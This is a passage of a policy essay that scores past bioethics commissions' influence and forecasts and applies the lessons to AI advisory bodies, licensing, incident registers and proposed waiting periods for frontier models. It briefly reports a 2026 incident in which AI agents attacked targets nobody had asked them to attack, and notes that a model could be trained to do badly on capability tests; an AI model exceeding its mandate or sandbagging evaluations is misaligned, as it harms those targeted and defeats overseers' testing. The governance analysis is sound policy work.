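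The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, tried to do the tracking publicly, while it could still affect officials. In May 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute unveiled a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission the same day to study the implications. The commission's report that December made 18 recommendations, according to *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012). The Wilson Center's *President's Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* (2011), a notice for a meeting on the report, criticized it for containing little about accountability. The Wilson Center launched an online scorecard in February 2012, which at the time listed "no activities identified" by the president's office on the first recommendation, as the Center for Genetics and Society noted.

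Medical Xpress' *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012) reports that after eighteen months the government had taken some action on 13 of the 17 recommendations tracked, but had completed none. Six of the 17 had asked for action within those eighteen months, and five of those six had led to some activity.

These figures give a success rate of 76% if "some activity" counts as success, and zero if it doesn't. The activity included a new White House working group, a national plan for the bioeconomy, and the last of three meetings between the United States, Britain and China. The government might well have done all of this without the commission. Two of the four neglected recommendations dealt directly with safety. They were for a risk assessment before anyone released synthetic organisms into the environment, and for reliable ways to contain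 them. A scorecard's entries for individual recommendations are therefore more useful than its total.

### Would officials have done it anyway?

Fetal research had stopped until the National Commission could give its advice. The commission made it the subject of its first report, in May 1975, and by July the government had turned the recommendations into regulations. The timing suggests influence, but Riley and Merrill (2005), in *Regulating Reproductive Genetics*, cite the judgment of the commission's staff director, Michael Yesley, that the recommendations resembled legislation proposed before the commission met. The commission may have contributed less to the content of the rules than to their acceptance. Senator James Buckley, who had wanted to prohibit most of this research, and Senator Edward Kennedy, who had wanted to leave the question to a commission, both helped choose its members.

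*Defining Death* raises the same doubt. One former staff member told Gray that the commission was determined to uphold an "emerging consensus". If doctors and lawyers were already moving towards the new definition, the report may have led states to pass laws a few years earlier than they otherwise would have.

In *The Impact of Bioethical Advice in Legal Frameworks*, a law thesis in favour of national ethics committees, Hartmann (2020) argues that these committees have gained real power over policy. Hartmann compares their opinions with European and American policy on artificial insemination, surrogacy and cloning. But a match between advice and law does not show which influenced the other. Hartmann also remarks that a committee would have no reason to recommend a policy that was bound to fail later. If members choose advice that politicians will accept, the politicians are influencing the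 committee.

A scorer can reduce this problem by collecting the bills, agency drafts and professional guidelines that existed before the commission reported, and crediting the commission only for what changed afterwards. Official explanations of why a policy changed also help. A rule required agencies to publish their answers to the President's Commission, so scorers can check the reasons they gave. There is usually no such record for later commissions' reports.

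### Can a report matter if nobody adopts it?

Brian and Cook‐Deegan think that legislation and regulations are too narrow a test. A commission can also give politicians time while tempers cool, set out the points of disagreement, or educate the public. It can even help a politician who rejects its advice. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended federal funding for some embryo research, including, under certain conditions, the creation of embryos for research. Within hours, President Clinton rejected the creation of embryos, which let him position himself to the right of the panel. He accepted many of the other recommendations.

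The purpose of a commission can be delay. Yesley wrote in 1978 that a commission may help people agree or help politicians avoid acting. Riley and Merrill judge that American commissions have been better at the second. On that view, a report that leads to no action may have done what the people who requested it wanted.

The claim that commissions educate the public is easier to test. Riley and Merrill compared American opinion polls on reproductive technology from 1978 and 2004 and found them "remarkably similar", after a quarter of a century of commissions. People may have understood the subject better in 2004 without changing their opinions, but anyone defending the claim would need evidence of that.

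There is better evidence that commissions affect how specialists argue. Judges cited the report on life-sustaining treatment in dozens of cases, three of them in the Supreme Court. John Evans and J. Benjamin Hurlbut both criticise expert bodies for narrowing public debate, which assumes that these bodies shape it. The claim that a commission framed the debate is too vague to score by itself, but a scorer could check a narrower claim, such as that courts began using a report's distinction only after the report appeared.

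### The same verdict in Britain and the United States

The Ethics Advisory Board and the Warnock Committee gave similar advice on embryo research, but only the British advice became law. The US board ceased to exist in 1980, and Riley and Merrill find that the government made no effort to permit federal funding until 1994. According to the President's Council on Bioethics, a later ethics committee met only twice, in 1988 and 1989, before a dispute over abortion paralysed the group it reported to.

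In 1996 Congress barred all federal funding of embryo research through an amendment to a spending bill. It has to renew the bar with each new bill, and has kept doing so. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a list by a Southern Baptist policy group that supports the bar, shows it in both the House and Senate bills for the 2026 budget year. Deadlock may have ended the proposed cloning ban, but it has not ended this bar, because the bar is part of a spending bill that Congress needs to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* describes this bill as typically the largest single source of discretionary funds for non-defence domestic programmes.

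The comparison shows that favourable advice was not enough to produce a law or a grant. Riley and Merrill attribute the British result mainly to a government that was committed to legislating and controlled Parliament firmly enough to overcome opposition. An American president can't count on Congress in the same way, even when the president's party controls it. The comparison can't show whether Britain would have passed a similar Act without the Warnock Committee. The two countries also differ in their health services and in the politics of abortion, so a scorer can't attribute the whole difference to any one cause.

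The lack of federal money did not stop IVF in America either. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, less than three and a half years after Louise Brown, and private clinics went on to treat large numbers of patients. Federal research rules mostly apply to work the government funds, so the government gave up much of its power to regulate embryo research when it refused to fund it. Private laboratories did not have to publish what they found. A 1992 law required clinics to report their success rates, but it set no penalty for failing to do so and barred regulators from using the programme to supervise medical practice.

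Italy restricted IVF treatment itself. Law 40 of 2004 banned donor eggs and sperm, limited doctors to creating three embryos at a time, and required them to transfer all of these together. The Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and the single-transfer rule in 2009 and the donor ban in 2014. In 2015 it opened IVF to fertile couples at risk of passing on a serious inherited disease, so that they could have their embryos tested. The ban on embryo research remained in force.

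Italy offers a better test of a rule than the comparison between Britain and America, because researchers can look at the same clinics before and after a change. They could check, for example, whether multiple births fell after 2009, allowing for better laboratory methods, changes in patients' ages, and couples who stopped going abroad for treatment. This would measure the law's effect, but it would show a commission's influence only if someone could trace the statute, or the judgments against it, to a commission's advice.

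### Does bioethics cost lives?

In *The moral imperative for bioethics*, an August 2015 Boston Globe article, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the main duty of bioethicists was to "get out of the way". People worldwide lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and early death in 2010, so even a year's delay to an effective treatment could mean death or disability for millions. He thought the harm from delay was certain, whereas critics could only guess at future harm from research, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He wanted to protect individuals from identifiable harm but thought existing safeguards were ample.

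The philosopher Susan Dwyer (2015) accepts that if 250,000 people a year die of a disease that research could make treatable, each year of delay leads to 250,000 deaths, but she points out that Pinker does not name any case in which ethical scrutiny caused such deaths. Early in a project, nobody knows whether the treatment will work. With a 10% chance of success and a delay of 77 days, the expected loss is 250,000 × (77 ÷ 365) × 0.1, or about 5,300 lives. That is still a large number, so a sceptic can't dismiss Pinker's argument just by saying that most research fails.

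Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider supplied the kind of case that Pinker lacked. They studied ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. American hospitals had to obtain full informed consent and recruited far fewer patients than British hospitals, which did not. Whitney and Schneider estimated that the American rules delayed the result by eight months. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation:

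19,633 eligible patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

(The rounded figures actually multiply to about 6,600.)

Hunter objects that the eight months came mostly from asking patients for consent, which researchers ought to do whether or not a committee requires it. Hunter also argues that ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial of treatments for a very common condition, whereas delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Finally, Hunter argues that researchers waiting for approval work on something else, so the total amount of research hardly falls.

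The first two objections are strong, but the last one doesn't show that delay is harmless. Suppose research lowers the annual deaths from a disease by 1,000 every year. If review delays every project by 77 days, researchers may be just as busy, but each new treatment reaches patients 77 days later, and about 210 more of them die each year. The 77 days is Hunter's own figure for the average review time in New South Wales in 2012. Committees had the applications for 45 of those days, and researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to make changes.

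In reply to Pinker, the law professor Hank Greely suggested in Nature News' *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015) that gene splicing may have caused no disaster because scientists had agreed on precautions at Asilomar in 1975. That is possible, but the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that precautions worked, just as it is weak evidence that a ban worked. The bioethicist Alice Dreger supported Pinker's main argument but said he was wrong about the safeguards, because they often protect institutions better than patients. Jesse Gelsinger's death supports her point, since several layers of review failed to protect him.

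Pinker is partly right about prediction, since commissions and their critics were poor at predicting dates. But *Splicing Life* and Kass both got important specifics right, and doctors can watch for a side effect without knowing what year it will first appear. Pinker would rather deal with harms as they arise, but a harm that develops slowly, like the leukaemias in the Paris trial, may appear only after doctors have treated most of their patients.

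### Separating ethical delay from hard science

Much of this argument rests on confusing local review boards with national commissions. Local boards approve or change individual studies, and Whitney and Schneider's figures concern only them. National commissions cause delay, if at all, by persuading governments to ban or stop funding a whole field. In *Pinker on the Moral Imperative for Bioethics*, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch (2015) agreed with much of Pinker's article and did not read it as a call to abolish review boards. She was attracted to a different default, in which society welcomes a new technique unless there is strong reason to worry.

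For review boards, the most useful evidence would be a dated record of each project. If a trial gets approval after 77 days but has no drug supply until day 90, the review hasn't delayed it. If everything else was ready on the first day, the review delayed the trial by 77 days. Researchers could also compare start dates before and after a country replaces many local reviews with one. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found the evidence too limited to estimate the total burden, but concluded that repeated local review of the same study was likely to be burdensome.

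The benefits are harder to count. Astral Codex Ten's review of Whitney's later book concludes that the stricter American system of ethics review since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The first number is especially doubtful. Stuart Nicholls and colleagues looked at nearly 200 attempts to assess ethics review and found that most had measured administration rather than harm prevented. A fairer test would be to have independent doctors judge the original plans for a random sample of studies that boards had changed or refused, without telling the doctors what the boards decided.

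The best check on whether a national commission's advice changed the outcome is to look at a place where scientists were free to proceed. Research cloning was legal in Britain for about twelve years before anyone in the world made it work, so the main obstacle was the difficulty of the science. Early gene therapy trials were also approved long before they produced clear results. American embryo research is a better example of delay caused by policy, but the government withheld funding against the advice of its own ethics board, so the politicians who ignored the board were responsible for that delay.

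## How to use this record for AI ethics advisory bodies

Some of the bodies that now advise on artificial intelligence (AI) began in bioethics. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, grew out of a biotechnology panel that the Commission appointed in 1991. The German Ethics Council had written about embryo testing and organ donation before it turned to AI. Companies, the European Union and the United Nations have set up other bodies specifically for AI. Reports from 2019 and 2023 are now old enough to score.

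### Who advises on AI

In March 2018 the EGE published a statement of ethical principles for AI. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls the statement the cornerstone of the guidelines the EU planned to write next. The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from industry, universities and civil society to write them. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019 and set seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The Commission then invited companies, research institutes and public authorities to try out the group's checklist, according to Digitalisation World's *Artificial intelligence*.

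The group's members disagreed about whether to declare some uses of AI unacceptable. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had helped draft a list of "red lines", which included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. In a newspaper article that April, he complained that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and called the result "ethics washing". The published guidelines list these uses as "critical concerns" instead. Gray had similarly seen the members of the National Commission settle for wording that everyone could accept.

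In June 2019, however, after issuing the guidelines, the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some kinds of social scoring. The Act exempts military systems, so it contains no red line on weapons. Campaigners have continued to use the phrase, and launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in 2025. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

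Google named eight advisers to an outside AI ethics council on 26 March 2019. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) finds that companies' ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects, so the council might not have achieved much anyway.

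The German Ethics Council took much longer. The president of the German parliament asked it for a report in October 2020. The Council published *Humans and Machines* on 20 March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable chatbot model. The report covers medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Its main conclusion is that AI should extend what people can do and not replace them.

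The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 scientists. Its job is to summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The EU was still looking forward to the panel's first report when the co-chairs addressed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

On 16 November 2026 the EGE and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement. The Commission called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). In Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They would let low-risk uses of AI develop faster, and want stronger testing and human oversight for those that are high-risk, highly autonomous or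 hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that make them. A scorer could later check whether governments took the advice, but the statement's summary gives no dates or figures, so it contains little to test against events.

### Eight claims from 2019 and 2023

The table has four claims from the EU guidelines' introduction and list of critical concerns, and four from the German report's discussion of medicine. None of the claims has a date, so the test is whether each had come true by late 2026.

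| Claim | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| If AI is not trustworthy, people may be slow to adopt it (EU) | Most people surveyed in 2025 used AI, though fewer than half were willing to trust it | Not borne out |
| Scoring citizens can endanger their autonomy and lead to discrimination (EU) | A Dutch risk model counted foreign nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud | Borne out |
| People who confuse machines with humans could become attached to them (EU) | Many users are attached to chatbots that they know are machines | Borne out for attachment only |
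| Autonomous weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race (EU) | Several countries are developing them, but "uncontrollable" has no agreed measure | Too vague to check |
| Doctors who rely on AI may lose skills (Germany) | Doctors at Polish clinics found fewer growths without AI after they had become used to it | Borne out |
| Patients may form a kind of emotional relationship with a therapy app (Germany) | Users of several apps report one | Borne out |
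| Therapy apps may lead to cuts in the number of human therapists (Germany, as a disputed point) | No clear evidence | Undecided |
| Replacing doctors completely with AI would endanger patients (Germany) | No health service has tried it | Undecided |

The most interesting failure is the EU group's forecast that distrust would hold companies back, because the group used it to argue that ethics would be good for business. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Anyone who relied on the forecast when planning in 2019 would have been badly wrong, though people might have used AI even more if they had trusted it.

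Most of the correct forecasts were easy. The Dutch authorities were already using their risk model in 2019. People had confided in a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, so attachment to a much better one was a safe prediction. The warning about doctors' skills deserves more credit because it named a specific mechanism. The Polish study, published in 2025, covered four clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

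The table leaves out both bodies' main ideas. The German Council held that machines do not act and cannot bear responsibility, a philosophical position that no statistic could refute. The EU group described AI as still "domain-specific", meaning each system did one kind of job. That was fair in 2019, but within about four years a single chatbot could write essays, translate and program.

A fair record should also list what the advisers missed, as with the Ethics Advisory Board and twins. The EU group did not anticipate general-purpose models, and its advice on security dealt mostly with protecting AI systems from hackers. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

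### Why borrow from biomedicine?

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, uses the Warnock Committee as a model for governing AI. The committee's firm limit reassured the public and gave researchers legal certainty, and Harding thinks a similar process could let the public as well as companies decide what limits to set on AI.

The analogy is imperfect because the British compromise restricted research little at first, when no laboratory could reach the limit. A useful limit on the most advanced AI would restrict companies immediately, and they have far more money to oppose it than embryologists had. Warnock also reported to a government that was willing to legislate and had the votes to do so.

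Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, call bioethics a "success case" because debates about subjects such as cloning and stem cells gradually led to laws. AI ethics, by contrast, had mostly produced principles. Green cites a 2019 count of 84 sets, none from Africa or South America. Corrêa and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 software students and 105 professional developers responded to work-related ethical dilemmas. The researchers found no evidence that the profession's code of ethics influenced the participants' decisions. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that AI needs regulation and that lawmakers should copy the way bioethics turned moral concerns into enforceable rules.

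Bioethics is a less reliable model than this suggests. Congress never passed the cloning ban that two commissions wanted, and no Secretary acted on the Ethics Advisory Board's advice about IVF. Commissions' advice became law mainly in Britain. But the failures also support Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion. He Jiankui, for example, could ignore the American academies' ten conditions because no regulator enforced them.

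*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, draws lessons for AI from regulators instead of commissions. It compares British rules on medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concludes that AI needs independent regulators with legal powers, checks before products go on sale, monitoring afterwards, and a way for people to seek redress. It also warns that telling a safety regulator to promote growth or innovation can weaken its work on safety without much benefit to the public. The early history of gene therapy supports this warning, because NIH both paid for the research and oversaw it.

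### Where the comparison breaks down

Corrêa and colleagues also set out the objections of the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Doctors share the aim of restoring health, have a long tradition of professional ethics, and can lose their licences for misconduct. Software developers have no such common aim and need no licence. These differences are a strong objection to relying on codes of conduct, but a weaker one to licensing. British law licenses the clinic, so it does not depend on the good character of embryologists. A company that trains an advanced model needs thousands of expensive chips, so a regulator can find the company as easily as it can find a clinic.

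The differences between the technologies are more serious. One is that people often use an AI system widely before any commission has reported on it. IVF was also in use before the Ethics Advisory Board reported, but only three children had been born through it by then. An AI body will usually be too late to judge the current model, so it should concentrate on the next one, or on uses that have not spread yet.

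Developers also hold most of the evidence. After Dolly, other laboratories could try to clone a sheep themselves. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but they cannot see how it behaved in training or examine an unreleased successor. The AI company Anthropic publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but Ball quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

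The same language model can draft a letter, advise on a tumour and search a bank's software for weaknesses, whereas an IVF clinic's regulator knows roughly what the clinic will do with an embryo. Davies and Smakman point out that a system can work well in one setting and fail in another, so a test result for one use may be a poor guide to how the system performs in another.

Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) observes that in four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. The Warnock Committee needed two years, and Parliament took six more to legislate. If the EU group had started in 2018 and followed that timetable, the resulting law would have passed in 2026. Moral judgments go out of date more slowly than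 technical ones, so a commission can still take time over whether the state should score its citizens, but it cannot take two years to decide whether a particular model is safe.

### What the body may ask and see

A narrow question is easier to answer well. President Clinton's commission took 105 days to advise on cloning a child, whereas the National Commission's "special study" of future technology in general was barely coherent. Governments can apply this lesson to AI by asking about particular uses, such as marking exams or detecting benefit fraud. Existing bodies can take on many of these questions. WHO (2026), for example, has published advice for ethics committees and regulators on health research that involves AI. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computers, are present whatever the model is meant for, and these need a separate body with its own technical staff.

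The mandate should also require the government to reply, as agencies had to reply to the President's Commission. The deadline would have to be shorter than the 240 days those agencies had, because an AI model may be obsolete by then. The advisory body would also have to be permanent, because nobody was left to complain about late replies once the President's Commission had closed.

Jesse Gelsinger's death, which followed warning signs that his doctors had not promptly reported, is the best argument for a right to see evidence. The lesson applies fully to AI, and matters more there because outsiders have fewer other sources. Evaluators need to see failed tests, internal incidents and how the model behaves before the company adds safeguards. They also need permission to publish when they disagree with the company.

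Giving evaluators access to AI companies does little unless there is a penalty for obstructing them. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, on the model of bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist David Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. The gene therapy record supports Karpf, since NIH had required immediate reports of serious adverse events long before Gelsinger died, and most researchers ignored the rule.

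### Forecasts with numbers

John Biggers told the Ethics Advisory Board that IVF might add a 3% risk of abnormal offspring. The figure was too high, but it could be checked, unlike most of the Board's warnings. AI advisers should give probabilities and dates too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he believes AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". This prediction has a date but would still be hard to score, because "could" fits any outcome and people will disagree about what counts as "most major diseases".

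Because AI develops quickly, an advisory body can check its forecasts much sooner than researchers could check forecasts about IVF, which took decades of births. For example, it can forecast whether a model will pass a named test by next June and check the result then. If it published thirty one-year forecasts every year, it would have ninety results by the end of its fourth year. That would be enough for a meaningful Brier score, which no bioethics commission has ever had. Members should publish their individual probabilities, because a figure negotiated by the whole group may not match any member's own estimate.

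Numerical estimates will not settle the largest dispute, which is whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Lipsitch and Fouchier gave precise figures for the risk of a laboratory pandemic that differed by a factor of millions, and neither figure can be checked without an outbreak. An AI body should divide such a risk into smaller steps that happen more often. It could forecast how many times in the next year an AI agent will break into an outside system, and how often the developer will notice within a day.

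### Limits and expiry dates

Britain's 1990 Act limits embryo research both by an easily counted number, 14 days, and by the event that matters, the appearance of the primitive streak. AI rules can use either kind of limit. The EU's AI Act uses a number. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

That count will become less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, just as counting days became less useful when scientists grew embryo models from stem cells. Tests of what a model can do address the concern more directly, but a company may dispute the result or train a model to do badly on the test. The British solution therefore suits AI quite well. A rule could apply when a model passes either the computing threshold or a capability test, and someone other than the developer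 could run the test.

A threshold's exact definition matters as much as its type. The 2017 rules on gain-of-function research might not have covered a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, because such a virus was not virulent enough. An AI rule that covered only models good at designing weapons might exclude a weaker model that millions of people could use for fraud.

A sunset clause can end a rule that still has wide support, even though such clauses seem well suited to fast-changing technology. Clinton's proposed cloning ban would have expired while Congress was deadlocked over research cloning, although nearly everyone opposed cloning a child. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a professor of public affairs who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. If a future Congress enacted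 AI safety rules that expired after three years, a similar deadlock could easily remove them.

Expiry dates would do less harm if Congress attached them to a law's details. The law could give a regulator permanent authority but require it to renew every numerical threshold after two years. Licences could expire too. If officials failed to renew a licence, the company would have to stop, whereas the public would lose protection if they failed to renew a ban.

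### Counting incidents

The Nordic birth registers are a better model for an AI incident register than the patchy reporting of gene therapy trials, because their reports are compulsory and uniform. The EU advisers' joint statement recommends incident reporting and learning from near misses, and Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly.

The model applies only in part to AI because AI incidents, unlike births, are not clearly defined events. If an agent wrongly deletes a file and the user restores it a minute later, one company might record an incident and another might not. A regulator would have to define an incident and give examples before companies started reporting, or their totals would be as hard to combine as the 70 studies of birth defects after IVF.

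A register also needs to show how much people used each system. If one company reports 20 break-ins from 10 million hours of work by its agents and another reports 5 from 1 million, the second has the worse record, with 5 per million hours against 2. Companies already log much of this information for billing, so it should be cheaper to collect than medical histories. Davies and Smakman found that regulators in some other sectors had not run this kind of monitoring very well, and that better funding could help. They also suggest an ombudsman for complaints, which would bring in cases that companies had not noticed.

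### Licences and second looks

Mitochondrial donation in Britain is the best example in favor of licensing, because a regulator checked that each patient met the conditions. Licensing would make sense for companies that train the most capable AI models and for dangerous uses of AI, but nobody could approve each of the billions of requests people send to chatbots.

Once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. The company would therefore need a licence before releasing the model, and for some risks before using it internally. John Zhang transferred an embryo in Mexico to avoid American rules, and an AI company could likewise move its computers to another country. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments accept that no state, company or international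 organisation can manage all the risks alone. This supports agreements between the few countries that can build such models. A national licence would still be useful without such agreements, since it could control what companies sell at home.

A licensing body for AI must also work faster than Britain's did on mitochondrial donation. It could set a deadline for its decisions, but if missing the deadline meant it had to approve the application, companies would gain by submitting their evidence late.

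The last design choice, scheduling a review of past forecasts, needs the fewest resources. Nobody required the Ethics Advisory Board or the President's Commission to check which of their forecasts had come true, and neither existed long enough to do so. The EU's expert group came close to planning a review. In its guidelines, it called for "regular assessments" of long-term concerns such as artificial general intelligence, which many people in 2019 considered unrealistic. But the group's mandate ended in 2020, and nobody else was assigned the assessments in the guidelines.

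A better mandate would set a date for the first review of the body's forecasts, name outsiders to score them and reserve money for the work. A review every five years might be enough for a bioethics commission, but an AI body should have one every year. The AI body should also list the assumptions behind its advice, so that somebody notices when one of them, such as "AI is domain-specific", stops being true.

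### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would apply to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every such model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
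3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would slow progress across the industry, by blocking models that became more capable without matching gains in safety and security.

Leaders of other AI companies made similar appeals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems. In 1979, Roger Short wanted the same burden of proof for IVF.

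The biomedical record supports the second principle best. That principle combines independent testing with the power to refuse, which the American academies' conditions for embryo editing lacked. Amodei also wants these decisions to follow a defined process so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to refuse, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

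The waiting period is a newer idea. Its purpose is to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains. It has also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Two groups have estimated how much time these measures would gain:

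| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |
| Six-week delay in training one model | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | None |

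A waiting period gains little time because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, compare their result with Amodei's hope in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". They estimate that each day of a 60-day wait delays ASI by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, because the delay per day of waiting is already smaller for a 60-day wait than for a 14-day one.

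These figures should not count as two independent findings, since both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will develop. Nobody can score them directly either, because if Congress enacts a 60-day wait, we won't see when superintelligence would have arrived without it. Reviewers could instead test the model's other forecasts, such as how much each new system speeds up research, and trust the 126-day figure more if those prove accurate.

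Some critics think the whole approach is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models will come before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of this dispute depends on how long the safety research will take, which nobody has measured.

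Others distrust the source of the proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls it regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Sacks had asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but thinks Amodei should not design it, because Anthropic is winning the race that he wants to slow. A reader can accept that worry and still judge each rule on its merits. Amodei also proposes that states may pass stricter laws and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would make capture less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much of the essay but agrees with both proposals.

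Biomedicine offers evidence for both sides of Sacks's question. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused their most dangerous experiments in 2012, but they were a small group who worked on one virus and had no products to sell. He Jiankui needed only a few colleagues to break a much wider consensus against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Amodei argues for a law because one company's defection could put the public at risk, and He Jiankui's experiment supports that argument.

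A fixed waiting period also helps only if the harm appears before the period ends. The leukaemias in the Paris gene therapy trial took more than two years to appear, so a 90-day pause between patients would not have revealed them. If a flaw in an AI model appears on average once in 200 days of use, the chance of seeing it is about 7% in 14 days, 26% in 60 days and 36% in 90 days. AI testers have an advantage over doctors because they can run hundreds of copies of a model at once and fit months of use into a day. They cannot speed up testing in this way for harms that depend on how people change over time, such as attachment to a chatbot or the loss of a doctor's skills.

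Anthropic's experiment could show how long the wait should be. For each new model, the company's evaluators could publish the discovery date of each serious flaw, including those that users found after release. If most flaws turned up between day 15 and day 60, that would be a good reason to require the longer wait. If most turned up after day 90, none of the proposed periods would be long enough, and regulators would do better to require more testing instead of a longer wait.
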